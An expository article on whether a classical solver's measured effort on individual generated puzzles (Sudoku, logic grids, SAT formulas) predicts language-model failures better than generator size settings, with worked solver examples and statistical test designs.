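# Solver-measured hardness and generator size settings as predictors of AI failure on generated puzzles

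## Generator settings and the hardness of a single puzzle

Researchers often test the reasoning of language models on puzzles generated by a computer program, such as Sudoku grids, logic-grid puzzles ("who lives in the red house?"), Boolean formulas and planning problems. A program can produce as many puzzles as needed and check the answers automatically, and a new puzzle is unlikely to be in a model's training data. Researchers also need to tell hard puzzles from easy ones, and they usually judge difficulty by the generator's settings, such as the width of the grid or the number of clauses.

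Instead of using generator size settings to estimate hardness, researchers can run a classical solver on each puzzle and record how much computation it takes. A classical solver is a program that finds answers by exact rules and systematic search. It is still unclear whether this measure predicts AI models' failures better than size does, and the evidence from different kinds of puzzle conflicts.

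An *instance* is one finished puzzle or formula. A *generator setting* is a number that someone chooses before generation, and it describes the whole family of instances generated with it. *Solver-measured hardness* is any quantity that comes from running a classical solver on a single instance, and it describes only that instance.

### Starting from the answer

Many puzzle generators start with a solution and derive the clues from it. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for logic-grid puzzles, in which houses stand in a row, each with an occupant, a drink, a pet and so on, and the clues determine who has what. The program fills in the grid at random, then writes out all the clues that are true of it, such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3" or "the musician lives next to the coffee drinker". That list contains far more clues than the puzzle needs,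 so the program removes one at random and uses a solver to check whether the rest still allow only one solution. (A common way to check is to forbid the known solution and have the solver look for another.) If the solution is still unique, the clue stays out; otherwise, the program puts it back. It repeats this until removing any remaining clue would allow a second solution. The paper's prose describes this loop, but its pseudocode stops after the first successful removal. The puzzles have a median of only nine clues, which fits the prose much better.

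Sudoku works similarly, with cells in place of clues. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) blanks out cells of a complete valid grid. It checks a model's answer against the rules of Sudoku, because a grid with blanks may have several correct completions.

The removal loop fixes the size of the puzzle but leaves much else to chance. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat live in houses 1, 2 and 3. One run of the loop might end with the clues "Ann lives in house 1" and "Ben lives in house 2". Another might end with "Ann lives directly left of Ben" and "Ben lives directly left of Cat". The grid, the answer and the number of clues are the same, and every clue is necessary in both puzzles. But the first pair of clues gives two positions directly, whereas the second gives none until the reader combines the clues into a row of three, which fits in only one way. Lin and colleagues' program deliberately picks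 simple clues, such as those that name a house, for removal more often than others. That choice affects how hard the puzzles are, but the grid size doesn't reflect it.

### Why settings became the label

Generator settings take no effort to record, and the experimenter knows them before generating any puzzles. They also predict AI failure on average. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, turn Boolean formulas into short stories and ask models whether all the conditions can hold together. They class a puzzle as easy if its formula has 4 to 19 clauses, medium if it has 20 to 30 and hard if it has 31 to 50. Average accuracy over the models they tested fell from 76.3% on easy puzzles to 59.0% on medium ones and 53.3% on hard ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

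Other suites follow the same pattern with different settings. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 task generators, lists node counts for graphs, polynomial degrees for algebra and word lengths for language tasks as its "difficulty parameters". *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses a single number to control proof depth, the number of variables or plan length, depending on the task. When the quantity must be a whole number, the generator rounds at random, so 3.4 would sometimes become 3 and sometimes 4. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives its 21 grid puzzles four levels with names like "Human easy" and "Human hard", each corresponding to a puzzle size.

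Zeng and colleagues give an argument for this practice, which most benchmark papers do not. They design each of their 400 problem generators so that every lower-level problem is a subproblem of some higher-level one, or reduces to it. In their sorting example, adding an element smaller than all the others to the front of an array of length N gives an array of length N+1 whose sorted version contains the sorted version of the original. A model that can sort every array of length N+1 can therefore sort every array of length N.

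I think the argument is sound, but it depends on the word "every". It ranks whole families by what it takes to master them, so a particular longer array isn't necessarily harder than a particular shorter one. A list of twenty numbers already in order is probably easier than ten scrambled ones. The argument also doesn't apply to comparisons between two arrays of the same length.

Benchmark papers tend to report averages, which makes it easy to overlook variation in hardness among puzzles generated at the same setting. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), each reported accuracy is normally a mean over 20 random instances at one choice of parameters. Sudokus with similar numbers of givens, the digits filled in at the start, can differ in hardness. *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025) uses 2,293 six-by-six Sudokus, about 96% of which have 9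 to 11 givens. A standard rating, based on the hardest solving technique each puzzle requires, classes 93.5% of the full set as easy or medium and 6.5% as more advanced.

### Two formulas of the same size

Boolean formulas give the clearest example of the difference between size and hardness, because the whole calculation takes only a few lines. A *variable* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "Bob plays jazz". A *literal* is a variable or its negation. A *clause* joins literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. A formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. It is *SAT* (satisfiable) if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true, and *UNSAT* if none does. *Clause density*, α = m/n, is the number of clauses m divided by the number of variables n.

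A simple solver alternates between filling in forced values and guessing. When a clause has only one way left to be true, the solver fills in the value that the clause forces, which may in turn force a value in another clause. This is *unit propagation*. When no more values are forced, the solver makes a *decision* by picking an unassigned variable and guessing its value. If the guess leads to a contradiction, the solver *backtracks* by undoing the guess and trying the opposite value. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) runs a procedure of this kind on the SATBench formulas, always guessing "true" first, to produce worked solutions for training a model.

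Now take two formulas over the variables x and y.

- Formula A: (x), (not x or y), (not x or not y), (x or y)
- Formula B: (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

Each has 2 variables and 4 clauses, so the density is 2 in both cases, and both are UNSAT.

In formula A, the clause (x) has a single literal, so x must be true. Then (not x or y) holds only if y is also true. But this makes both literals of (not x or not y) false, so that clause fails. We reached this contradiction without using the clause (x or y) or making a guess. Since there is no guess to undo, the formula is UNSAT.

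Formula B has no such starting point. Every clause has two literals, so the solver can't deduce any value without guessing. If it guesses that x is true, (not x or y) forces y to be true, and (not x or not y) fails. The solver backtracks and makes x false. Now (x or y) forces y to be true, and (x or not y) fails. Both values of x lead to a contradiction, so the formula is UNSAT. The solver makes one guess and reaches two contradictions. These counts are the same if it guesses y first or tries false before true.

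A benchmark that labels formulas by their numbers of variables and clauses would give A and B the same label. But A has seven literals and B has eight, because one of A's clauses has only one literal, and that clause starts the propagation in A. Choosing a different partner for B would not fix the mismatch, since B uses all four of the two-literal clauses that exist over x and y, and dropping any one makes the formula SAT. Matching on size always leaves something out, and a small difference it misses may be what makes one instance easier.

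### What a better measure would be for

The most immediate use is labelling. A tier called "hard" should contain hard instances, and a clause count cannot guarantee that. Wei and colleagues give a four-clause example about three musicians: Carol plays rock, Alice does not play jazz, if Carol plays rock then Bob plays jazz, and if Bob plays jazz then so does Alice. Propagation alone refutes it, as with formula A. Sorting by clause count would put formula B, written as a story, in the same easy tier.

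A difficulty measure also helps testers choose which instances to give a model. With 20 instances at one setting and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. A tester who knew which instances were hard could at least give each batch the same mix. Uneven difficulty also matters in training. Zeng and colleagues move a model up a level once it solves 90% of the problems at its current top level. If 15% of the instances at some level were far harder than the rest, a model that solved all the others but none of these would stay at 85% and never move up. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), a generator of combinatorial problems, lets the experimenter change the parameter ranges beforehand or filter the finished instances by what the solver recorded.

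A measure must meet a higher standard to explain why a model fails than to label or sample puzzles. Wei and colleagues present their benchmark as a test of search, which means trying possibilities and backing out of dead ends. Falling accuracy on longer formulas is consistent with that reading, but it is equally consistent with a model losing track of long lists of conditions, whether or not they require search. Testing formulas of equal length that need different amounts of guessing would help separate the two explanations. Search would be the more likely cause if failures increased with the amount of guessing, and text length would be more likely if they did not.

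### The question

Among instances with the same settings, do those that cost a solver more also defeat models more often?

Let s be the generator settings, h the solver-measured hardness and F the event that a model fails. The question is whether P(F | s, h), the probability of failure given both, rises with h when s is fixed. A correlation between h and F across a whole benchmark does not answer this. Larger puzzles tend to require more work from solvers, and models tend to fail on them more often, so h and the failure rate can rise together even if h does not improve predictions already based on s.

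The two comparisons give very different results in *MathConstraint*. Between its easy release and its harder one, the median solver time rose from 0.20 to 2.52 seconds, and the accuracy of frontier models without tools fell from 72.6–87.6% to 18.5–66.9%. Within the harder release, however, Pati and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.15 between the logarithm of solver time and accuracy across models. Neither result quite answers the question, because the harder release admitted only instances that at least one frontier model had failed, which by itself lowers scores, and the −0.15 pools 39 types of problem with many different settings.

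A study of human solvers comes closer to the right design because it held puzzle size and density fixed while solver effort varied. In *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty*, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 Nonograms, puzzles in which numbers beside each row and column give the lengths of the runs of filled cells. Each had a ten-by-ten grid and a unique solution with half the cells filled. They ranked the puzzles by the number of contradictions a SAT solver encountered and took six from the low, middle and high parts of the ranking. Difficulty ratings from 67 participants did not correlate significantly with the contradiction counts, though six puzzles are too few to conclude much from that.

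### Candidate measures

*Solver counts* are the numbers of decisions, propagations or contradictions (called "conflicts" in solver manuals) that a solver logs on an instance. They depend partly on the solver, especially on whether it learns new clauses from contradictions. A *technique rating* scores a puzzle by the hardest human-style solving rule it requires. *Resolution proof length* is the number of steps in the shortest derivation of a contradiction from an UNSAT formula using the resolution rule. This rule combines a clause containing x with a clause containing "not x" into one clause that contains everything else from both. *Search-tree size* is the number of points that a guess-and-backtrack search visits before it finishes, counting the start and each branch it tries.

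| | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| Variables / clauses | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Literals | 7 | 8 |
| Decisions | 0 | 1 |
| Contradictions | 1 | 2 |
| Hardest technique | propagation | trying a value and refuting it |
| Shortest resolution proof | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Search-tree size | 1 | 3 |

All of these measures rank B as harder than A, but they can disagree on other formulas. One example is a chain of 50 variables in which the first must be true, each one forces the next to be true, and the last must be false. Propagation refutes it without any guesses, so it is easier than B by number of decisions. It is far harder than B by proof length, because its shortest resolution proof has 50 steps. All 51 clauses are necessary, and each step combines only two.

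## Counting a solver's guesses, conflicts and backtracks

Solver counts are the easiest of these measures to collect, because most solvers print them at the end of a run. But a count describes one search, and another solver, or the same solver with a different random seed, may take a much longer or shorter route through the same puzzle. A formula with five variables and six clauses is enough to show how the counters work and why they move:

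1. (not a or not c or d)
2. (not a or not c or not d)
3. (not a or c or e)
4. (not a or c or not e)
5. (a or b)
6. (a or not b)

It is UNSAT: clauses 1 to 4 rule out a being true, and clauses 5 and 6 rule out a being false.

### Plain backtracking

Suppose a solver guesses a, then b, then c, and always tries "true" first. The guesses for a and b force nothing. Once c is also true, clause 1 can only be true if d is true, but then clause 2 fails, which is the first conflict. The solver has now recorded three decisions, one propagation and one conflict.

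The solver undoes c and tries "false". Clause 3 forces e to be true and clause 4 fails, causing a second conflict. Both values of c have failed, so the solver goes back to b, makes it false, and repeats all the work on c, even though b had nothing to do with either failure. This adds another decision and two more conflicts. Last, the solver makes a false. Clause 5 forces b to be true, and clause 6 fails.

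The totals are four decisions, five propagations and five conflicts. The search tree has nine nodes, which are the starting point plus eight branches (two for a, two for b and four for c). The solver backtracks four times, once for each guess, because it has to undo every guess on an UNSAT formula.

### Learning from a conflict

A CDCL (conflict-driven clause learning) solver begins in the same way and reaches the same first conflict, but it traces the cause of the conflict before undoing anything. It starts from the failed clause, (not a or not c or not d), and finds that clause 1 forced d to be true. Combining the two clauses by the resolution rule removes d and leaves (not a or not c). The solver stops combining as soon as the clause contains only one literal whose value comes from the latest guess or its consequences. Here that literal is "not c", so the solver stores (not a or not c)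 as a *learned clause*.

The learned clause also determines how far the solver jumps back. Apart from c, it contains only a, so the solver keeps its guess for a and drops both c and b. With a true, the learned clause forces c to be false, clause 3 forces e to be true, and clause 4 fails, which is the second conflict. Combining clauses 4 and 3 gives (not a or c), and combining that with the learned clause gives (not a). The solver jumps back to the start. Now a must be false, clause 5 forces b to be true, and clause 6 fails. With no guess left to undo, the solver reports UNSAT.

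The table compares these runs with two others in which the solver guesses c straight after a.

| | Backtracking: a, b, c | Backtracking: a, c | CDCL: a, b, c | CDCL: a, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Propagations | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Conflicts | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Backtracks or jumps | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Search-tree nodes | 9 | 5 | – | – |

Learning matters much more when there are more irrelevant variables. If ten variables like b stood between a and c, plain backtracking would make 2,048 decisions and run into 2,049 conflicts. The CDCL solver would make 12 decisions and still run into only three conflicts.

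A CDCL run on an UNSAT formula also gives a resolution proof, a correspondence that *Too much information* (2022) describes as well known. In the example, the solver uses one resolution step for the first learned clause, two for the second and two for the final contradiction. These five steps are the minimum, since the contradiction needs all six clauses. On larger formulas, a solver usually takes many steps that the shortest proof doesn't need, so its counts depend on both the formula and the solver's choices.

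Real CDCL solvers also choose the next variable by an activity score, simplify the formula before and during the search, and restart from time to time. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) summarises these techniques, each of which affects the counters.

### Counts or seconds

Running time depends on the processor and on whatever else the machine is doing, but counts of guesses, conflicts and backtracks do not, provided the solver, its settings and its seed stay fixed. Williams (2026) chose counts for this reason in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*. In one check, he reran 62 finished solver calls with a longer time limit, and every call gave the same counts.

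A count can miss work. Many solvers simplify the problem before searching, a stage called *presolve*, and the search counters record nothing if presolve solves the problem. A conflict may also take far longer to process in a formula with a million clauses than in one with six. Counter names can also mislead. MiniSat, a widely used CDCL solver, includes guessed values in its "propagations" count, so its figure for the example would be higher than the one in the table.

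### Guessing order and luck

The two backtracking columns in the table differ only because one solver happened to guess c before b. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured how large such differences can get. They took solvers that choose the next guess by a score and made them break ties at random. Where ties were rare, they also treated all choices within a set percentage of the best score as tied. Then they ran the same solver on the same puzzle 10,000 times.

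One test puzzle was a partly filled 11-by-11 Latin square, a grid in which each symbol must appear once in every row and column. Half of the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, and 5% had not finished after a million.

Gomes and colleagues describe these run lengths as *heavy-tailed*. The chance that a run needs more than x backtracks falls roughly as C·x^(−α), where C is a constant and α lies between 0 and 2. With α = 1, for example, runs longer than 2,000 backtracks would be half as common as runs longer than 1,000. Under a normal distribution, such extreme runs would practically never occur. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a sample keeps jumping as more runs are added. The average jumped this way for the Latin square, whereas the median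 quickly settled at 1.

Earlier researchers had found "exceptionally hard" formulas among otherwise easy ones, and Gomes and colleagues report that adding a little randomness to the solver let some runs solve them quickly. The formulas were hard partly because of an unlucky match with the solver's fixed order of guesses. This also suggests restarting runs that don't finish quickly. If half of all runs finish within one backtrack, a solver that gives up after one backtrack and restarts with new random choices will fail ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

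These figures don't transfer directly to modern solvers. According to *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020), the heavy-tail explanation fits randomised backtracking on SAT formulas but not CDCL solvers, which keep their learned clauses and activity scores when they restart. Restarts help even fully deterministic CDCL solvers. The results from 2000 are best read as a warning about how wide the spread can be, not as an estimate for any current solver.

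Luck affects the count less when the solver must search the whole tree, because a good early guess cannot end the run, but it still has some effect. Watanabe (2013), in *Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method*, measured Sudoku difficulty by the number of nodes that plain backtracking visits to confirm that a puzzle has only one solution. His program guesses in the cell with the fewest possible digits. For a 2012 puzzle that he believed was the hardest then in existence, the count was 3,599 when the program broke ties by taking the top-left cell, and averaged about 2,257 over 100 runs with random tie-breaking. Because the top-left rule depends on the grid's orientation, rotating a puzzle can change its score.

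Watanabe then searched for a puzzle with a higher count and found one averaging about 100,571 nodes, roughly 44 times as many. He acknowledged in a note added to the abstract that people can solve it easily by hand. His program could only eliminate digits and guess, so it could still need thousands of guesses for a puzzle that can be solved with another technique.

### One puzzle, several encodings

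Before a solver can work on a puzzle, someone has to write it as clauses or equations, and there is usually more than one way to do that. Williams treats measured effort as a function of the puzzle, the solver, the formulation and the task, and he designed his study to vary them separately. His main collection has 32,000 Sudokus, 500 for each number of givens from 17 to 80, all with exactly one solution. He added 64 much harder puzzles, with 21 to 26 givens, from an online Sudoku forum's collection.

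Williams ran two of his formulations on the same solver, HiGHS, which handles equations and inequalities over whole numbers. The *assignment* formulation has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of cell and digit, 729 in all, and equations such as "exactly one cell in this row contains a 7". The *cell-value* formulation has a number from 1 to 9 for each cell. For each of the 810 pairs of cells that must differ, it also has a yes-or-no variable recording which of the two is larger. HiGHS repeatedly solves an easier version of the problem in which variables may take fractional values, and Williams counted the steps this took, called *linear programming (LP) iterations*. A third formulation used Google's CP-SAT solver, which accepts the rule "these nine cells are all different" directly.

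With HiGHS's normal settings, the assignment formulation needed no LP iterations on any of the 32,000 puzzles. The cell-value formulation needed none on most of them but a very large number on some. Among the 500 puzzles with 17 givens, finding the solution took a median of about 43,000 iterations and a maximum of 4,352,781, but 41 puzzles needed none. Someone building a benchmark from these counts would therefore rate puzzles with equally many givens as equally hard under the first formulation but as widely varying in hardness under the second.

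Williams proves a result that helps explain the gap. In the cell-value formulation, the fractional version of the problem does not enforce the Sudoku rules, so the empty cells can take any values between 1 and 9. In the assignment formulation, it enforces enough of the rules to determine the whole solution whenever the puzzle can be solved using only *naked singles* (cells where only one digit is possible) and *hidden singles* (digits with only one possible cell in some row, column or block). These two elementary techniques solve 29,658 of the 32,000 puzzles.

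Changes that leave a puzzle logically the same also altered the counts. Williams renamed the digits of 12 puzzles in 20 random ways, for instance by turning every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 4. The number of LP iterations under the cell-value formulation varied for six of the puzzles. For one, proving the solution unique took anywhere from 0 to 15,563 iterations. The formulation compares digits by size, so renaming them gives the solver different inequalities.

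In another experiment, Williams added correct givens one at a time. Most additions changed nothing and most of the rest reduced the work, but 38 of 2,489 made the solution harder to find. One raised the number of iterations from 5,690 to 55,415.

Switching presolve off almost completely changed the order of the 64 harder puzzles. For finding a solution, the rank correlation between the counts with and without presolve was about 0.09 under both HiGHS formulations. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the puzzles in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Changing the solver had a similar effect. HiGHS's iterations under the assignment formulation and CP-SAT's count of branches had a rank correlation of only 0.08 for finding solutions and 0.41 for proving them unique.

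These results probably overstate the problem for other benchmarks. The cell-value formulation, which Williams introduced in earlier work on teaching, hides most of the puzzle's logic from the solver. A CDCL solver working on a standard set of clauses might well give steadier rankings. But encoding matters there too. Williams cites earlier work in which adding logically redundant clauses to a SAT encoding of Sudoku helped solvers.

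### Finding a solution and ruling out others

A solver can stop at the first solution it finds if it only has to solve the puzzle, but to check that the solution is unique, as generators do, it must also rule out all others.

In Williams's main collection, puzzles that took more effort to solve also tended to take more effort to prove unique. Under the cell-value formulation, 1,928 puzzles needed LP iterations for both tasks, and proving uniqueness typically took 1.64 times as many as finding the solution. The rank correlation between the two tasks was 0.78 among puzzles with equal numbers of givens. On the 64 harder puzzles, the correlation, unadjusted for givens, depended heavily on how he measured effort. It was 0.03 for the assignment formulation, 0.40 for the cell-value formulation, 0.50 for CP-SAT's own overall measure of work and 0.88 for CP-SAT's branches.

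A generator has to check that each puzzle has only one solution, so it can record the solver's counts from that check without an extra run. But testers usually ask an AI model only for the solution, so the effort of finding it seems the more natural predictor of failure. The distinction between finding a solution and proving it unique disappears when naked and hidden singles complete a puzzle, because a chain of forced moves also proves that no other solution exists.

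### Predicting the work in advance

Computer scientists have long tried to use the features of an instance to predict how much work a solver will do. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) reviews this research and calls the resulting models *empirical performance models*. Researchers run a solver on many instances, compute features of each and fit a statistical model that predicts running time on new instances. Some models also take the solver's settings as inputs, so that a user can choose the best settings for each instance. Researchers who wanted to explain difficulty as well as predict it called their models *empirical hardness models*. To test whether puzzle features predict AI failures, researchers can use the same method but predict an AI model's errors instead of a solver's running time.

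In a small example from his study, Williams gave each number of givens its own baseline, so that the other features could only explain differences among puzzles with the same number of givens. He then added three kinds of features: how evenly the givens are spread over the grid and over the digits, how many digits are still possible in the average empty cell, and how many cells stay empty once naked and hidden singles can fill no more.

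The number of cells that singles leave empty was by far the best predictor of CP-SAT's work. On held-out puzzles, the number of givens alone explained 34% of the variance in the effort of finding a solution (on a log scale). Adding whether singles finish the puzzle raised this to 90%, and using the number of cells left empty raised it to 95%. Most of that gain comes from separating trivial puzzles from the rest, but among the puzzles that singles don't finish, the share of variance explained still rose from 5% to 50%.

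The features helped less with the cell-value formulation. Where the solver needed any LP iterations to find a solution, the explained share rose from 27% to 34%. Over the whole collection it rose only from 65.3% to 66.0%, and the average size of the errors increased. On the 64 harder puzzles, the best feature, the number of cells left after filling in singles, is useless. Singles can't fill any cells in those puzzles, so the number left is always 81 minus the number of givens.

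Using the features also saved little time. Computing all of them for a set of 88 puzzles took 0.098 to 0.105 seconds, while finding the solutions with CP-SAT took 0.102 to 0.107 seconds. For puzzles of standard size, an experimenter can therefore run the solver to measure how hard it works, instead of predicting this from the features.

### Backbones and backdoors

Some researchers have looked for measures that depend on the structure of an instance rather than on one search through it. The *backbone* of a SAT formula is the set of literals that are true in every satisfying assignment. Kilby, Slaney and colleagues (2005) explain in *Backbones and Backdoors in Satisfiability* that the backbone might matter because a solver has more chances to guess wrongly when more values are fixed.

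A *backdoor* is a set of variables that, once given values, leaves the rest of the formula easy to solve. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Ryan Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) introduced the idea to help explain why solvers can handle some formulas with up to a million variables. A backdoor is *weak* if at least one choice of values leaves an easy formula with a solution, and *strong* if every choice leaves an easy formula, whether or not it has a solution.

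The six-clause formula has a strong backdoor consisting of a and c. Whatever values they take, propagation alone solves the rest, and no single variable is enough. The size of the smallest backdoor doesn't depend on the order of a solver's guesses, so it is steadier than a count of decisions. But it does depend on which formulas count as easy. Fast methods exist for formulas in which no clause has more than two literals. If those count as easy, a alone is a strong backdoor, and the size drops from two to one.

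Kilby and colleagues tested these measures on sets of random formulas, holding the numbers of variables and clauses constant within each set. Their outcome was the logarithm of the number of search nodes that the backtracking solver satz visited, not an AI model's failures. For UNSAT formulas with 50 variables, this outcome had a correlation of 0.74 with the size of the smallest strong backdoor. For SAT formulas of the same size the correlation was 0.37, but that figure covers only the 395 out of 1,000 formulas with a strong backdoor of at most three variables. The size of the smallest weak backdoor barely predicted the solver's work on formulas with 100 or more variables. The correlation with backbone size changed sign, from −0.88 at 20 variables to +0.48 at 225.

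Computing these measures takes a lot of computer time. To find strong backdoors, Kilby and colleagues tried every small set of variables with every combination of values. A formula with 50 variables has 19,600 sets of three, each with eight combinations of values, so sets of three alone can require 156,800 solver calls. They could not go beyond 50 variables. Testing whether a literal belongs to the backbone takes another full solver call, and Kilby and colleagues prove that no fast method can be sure of finding even a fixed fraction of the backbone unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Even finding a backdoor may not help much. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows, under a complexity assumption, that some formulas have backdoors that are easy to find but whose correct values are hard to work out.

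The *backdoor key fraction* is meant to measure how the variables in a backdoor depend on each other. It is the share of backdoor variables whose value is fixed once the others are set. Escamocher, Siala and O'Sullivan (2018) point out in *From Backdoor Key to Backdoor Completability* that it is useless for puzzles with a single solution. In these puzzles, giving all but one of the backdoor variables their correct values leaves only one correct value for the last, so the fraction is 1 whenever the backdoor is non-empty. It is therefore unsuitable for ordinary Sudokus and logic-grid puzzles.

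Their alternative, *backdoor completability*, is the share of ways to fill in a backdoor without breaking a rule that can be extended to a full solution, averaged over all minimal backdoors. It can still distinguish between puzzles that each have a unique solution, because the number of legal fillings that can't be extended varies. On 1,200 random constraint problems, its correlation with the solver's effort was −0.975, against 0.590 for the key fraction. Both correlations are inflated because Escamocher and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty and averaged them in groups of 50, which hides most of the variation between individual problems. For each Latin square instance, they generated 100 minimal backdoors and sampled 20 ways of filling in each one, so they used 2,000 samples to estimate the difficulty of a puzzle that a solver could have solved directly.

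### What a benchmark should record

For most benchmarks, then, the practical choice is to run a solver and record its counts. A figure such as "412 conflicts" is only useful if readers know how to reproduce it, so the record should name the solver and its version, the encoding, any settings that differ from the defaults, and whether the solver was finding a solution or proving it unique. Williams reports all of this, including that he ran HiGHS 1.15.1 with one thread and presolve on. But he used a single solver seed, so we can't tell how much his counts depend on the solver's random choices. A second solver is also a useful check, and research on Tseitin formulas, which encode parity conditions on a graph, has used six solvers.

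Running a solver with several seeds is better than running it with one, as long as the benchmark reports more than the mean. Lin and colleagues averaged over 32 runs for their logic-grid puzzles. If run lengths varied as they do for the Latin square, about one in seven batches of 32 would include a run of more than 100,000 backtracks. That run alone would push the batch's average above 3,000, even though the median is 1. The median, quartiles and longest run together describe the results much better than the mean does.

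The record should also include the time limit and the number of runs that hit it. Williams first ran the cell-value formulation with a limit of one second per run, which left 2,576 runs unfinished. Dropping them would have removed many of the hardest cases, so he reran them with limits of up to five minutes until all had finished.

The spread matters because noise in a hardness measure can hide a real link with AI failures. Renaming a puzzle's digits shows how much noise there might be. Across ten of Williams's puzzles, the variance in log effort was 5.84 between labellings of the same puzzle and 13.04 between the puzzles' averages. If those figures were typical, using a single labelling would shrink any true correlation by about a sixth. The loss would probably be greater among puzzles of equal size, because the ten puzzles had different numbers of givens, which widened the differences between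 them.

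## How to test a hardness measure against a size setting

A model's accuracy can fall steeply as solver conflicts rise, even when conflicts don't contribute to its failures. Suppose a model attempts 50 small puzzles and 50 large ones, and we divide each group into low-conflict and high-conflict puzzles using a solver's conflict counts.

| Solved | Low-conflict | High-conflict | All |
|---|---|---|---|
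| Small | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Large | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| All | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Accuracy is 36 points lower on the high-conflict puzzles (p-value of about 0.0002 on a standard significance test), but the gap comes entirely from the mix of sizes. Within each size, conflicts make no difference to accuracy. Large puzzles make up 80% of the high-conflict group but only 20% of the low-conflict group, and the model's accuracy is 60 points lower on them. Multiplying the 60-point difference in the share of large puzzles by the 60-point difference in accuracy gives the 36-point gap.

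In logic-grid puzzles and random formulas, size and solver effort tend to rise together, which makes their effects on accuracy hard to separate. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether models can ask for the missing fact in a puzzle, reports separate correlations between accuracy and the number of variables, the number of constraints, the search depth and the expected number of guesses. If these quantities rise together, separate correlations can't show which of them affects accuracy.

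Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar effect in programs that predict when an AI coding agent will fail. They scored each program by AUROC. This measure pairs every failed run with every successful one and gives the share of pairs in which the failed run had the higher predicted risk. Ties count as half, and chance is 0.5. One program ignored the run itself and used only the number of other models that had failed the same task. It scored 0.92 because 99.66% of the pairs compared runs on different tasks. On pairs from the same task it could only score 0.5, since it gave both runs the same risk.

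Pairing each of the 40 failures in the table with each of the 60 successes gives 2,400 pairs, of which 1,650 compare a small puzzle with a large one and 750 compare puzzles of equal size. The conflict count scores 0.69 as a predictor of failure over all the pairs, but exactly 0.5 over the pairs of equal size.

Pooling results can also hide a real correlation. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.18 between a measure of language similarity and performance when results from three models are pooled, but correlations of +0.37 to +0.60 within each model. So a flat pooled curve of AI failure against solver conflicts is not good evidence that solver effort is irrelevant.

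### Ranking puzzles of the same size

The simplest fair test compares only puzzles of the same size. For each size, the experimenter pairs every puzzle the model failed with every puzzle it solved, and counts the pairs in which the failed puzzle has more solver conflicts. The experimenter then adds up these counts across all sizes and divides by the total number of pairs. A result clearly above one half means that, among puzzles of the same size, the model fails more often on those with more conflicts.

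To check that the result isn't luck, the experimenter can shuffle the conflict counts among puzzles of the same size, recalculate the share, and repeat thousands of times. The shuffled results show what a measure unrelated to failure would score. *Pinocchio* (2026), a tool that estimates whether a language model's answer is correct, passed this kind of test with shuffling only within each question.

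Williams used a related method to compare two measures of solver effort on Sudokus. He grouped the puzzles by number of givens, ranked them within each group on both measures, subtracted the group's average rank, and correlated the resulting values. The same calculation works with a model's success rate in place of the second measure, although groups with more variation in rank have more influence on the result.

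These tests need more puzzles than benchmarks usually have at one setting. Suppose a model solves 55% of the easier half of the puzzles at some size and 45% of the harder half. An experimenter needs about 390 puzzles in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 puzzles in total, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points. Pooling pairs of same-size puzzles from several sizes helps, because each size adds evidence and puzzles of different sizes are never compared.

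### Adding conflicts to a size model

A logistic regression answers the same question in a form that can take in other features. It models the logarithm of the odds of success, where the odds are the chance of solving a puzzle divided by the chance of failing. The experimenter fits two versions:

- Size only: log(p / (1 − p)) = a_s
- Size and conflicts: log(p / (1 − p)) = a_s + b · log(1 + c)

Here p is the probability of solving the puzzle, c is its conflict count, and a_s is a separate baseline for each size s. The logarithm prevents a few very large counts from dominating the fit, and adding 1 keeps it defined when there are no conflicts. If b is −0.3, multiplying 1 + c by ten halves the odds of success.

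Separate baselines for each size matter because accuracy may drop suddenly at some size. A straight line through the sizes would fit such a drop badly, and solver conflicts could then seem to explain the part of the size effect that the line missed.

*Log loss* measures how well each version predicts the outcomes. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the regression gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. On the table's data, with conflicts coded as low or high, a model that predicts 60% for every puzzle has a loss of 0.673. Conflicts alone lower the loss to 0.604, and size alone lowers it to 0.468. Adding conflicts to size leaves it at 0.468, so in this data conflicts don't improve the predictions once size is included.

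Adding a predictor can never worsen the best fit on the data used for fitting, so a gain counts only if it appears on held-out instances. All runs of a puzzle, and all relabelled copies of it, belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the regression could be tested on a puzzle that was also used to fit it. A harder test withholds every instance of one size. Size must then enter the regression as a number, because a separate baseline can't be fitted for a size that is missing from the fitting data.

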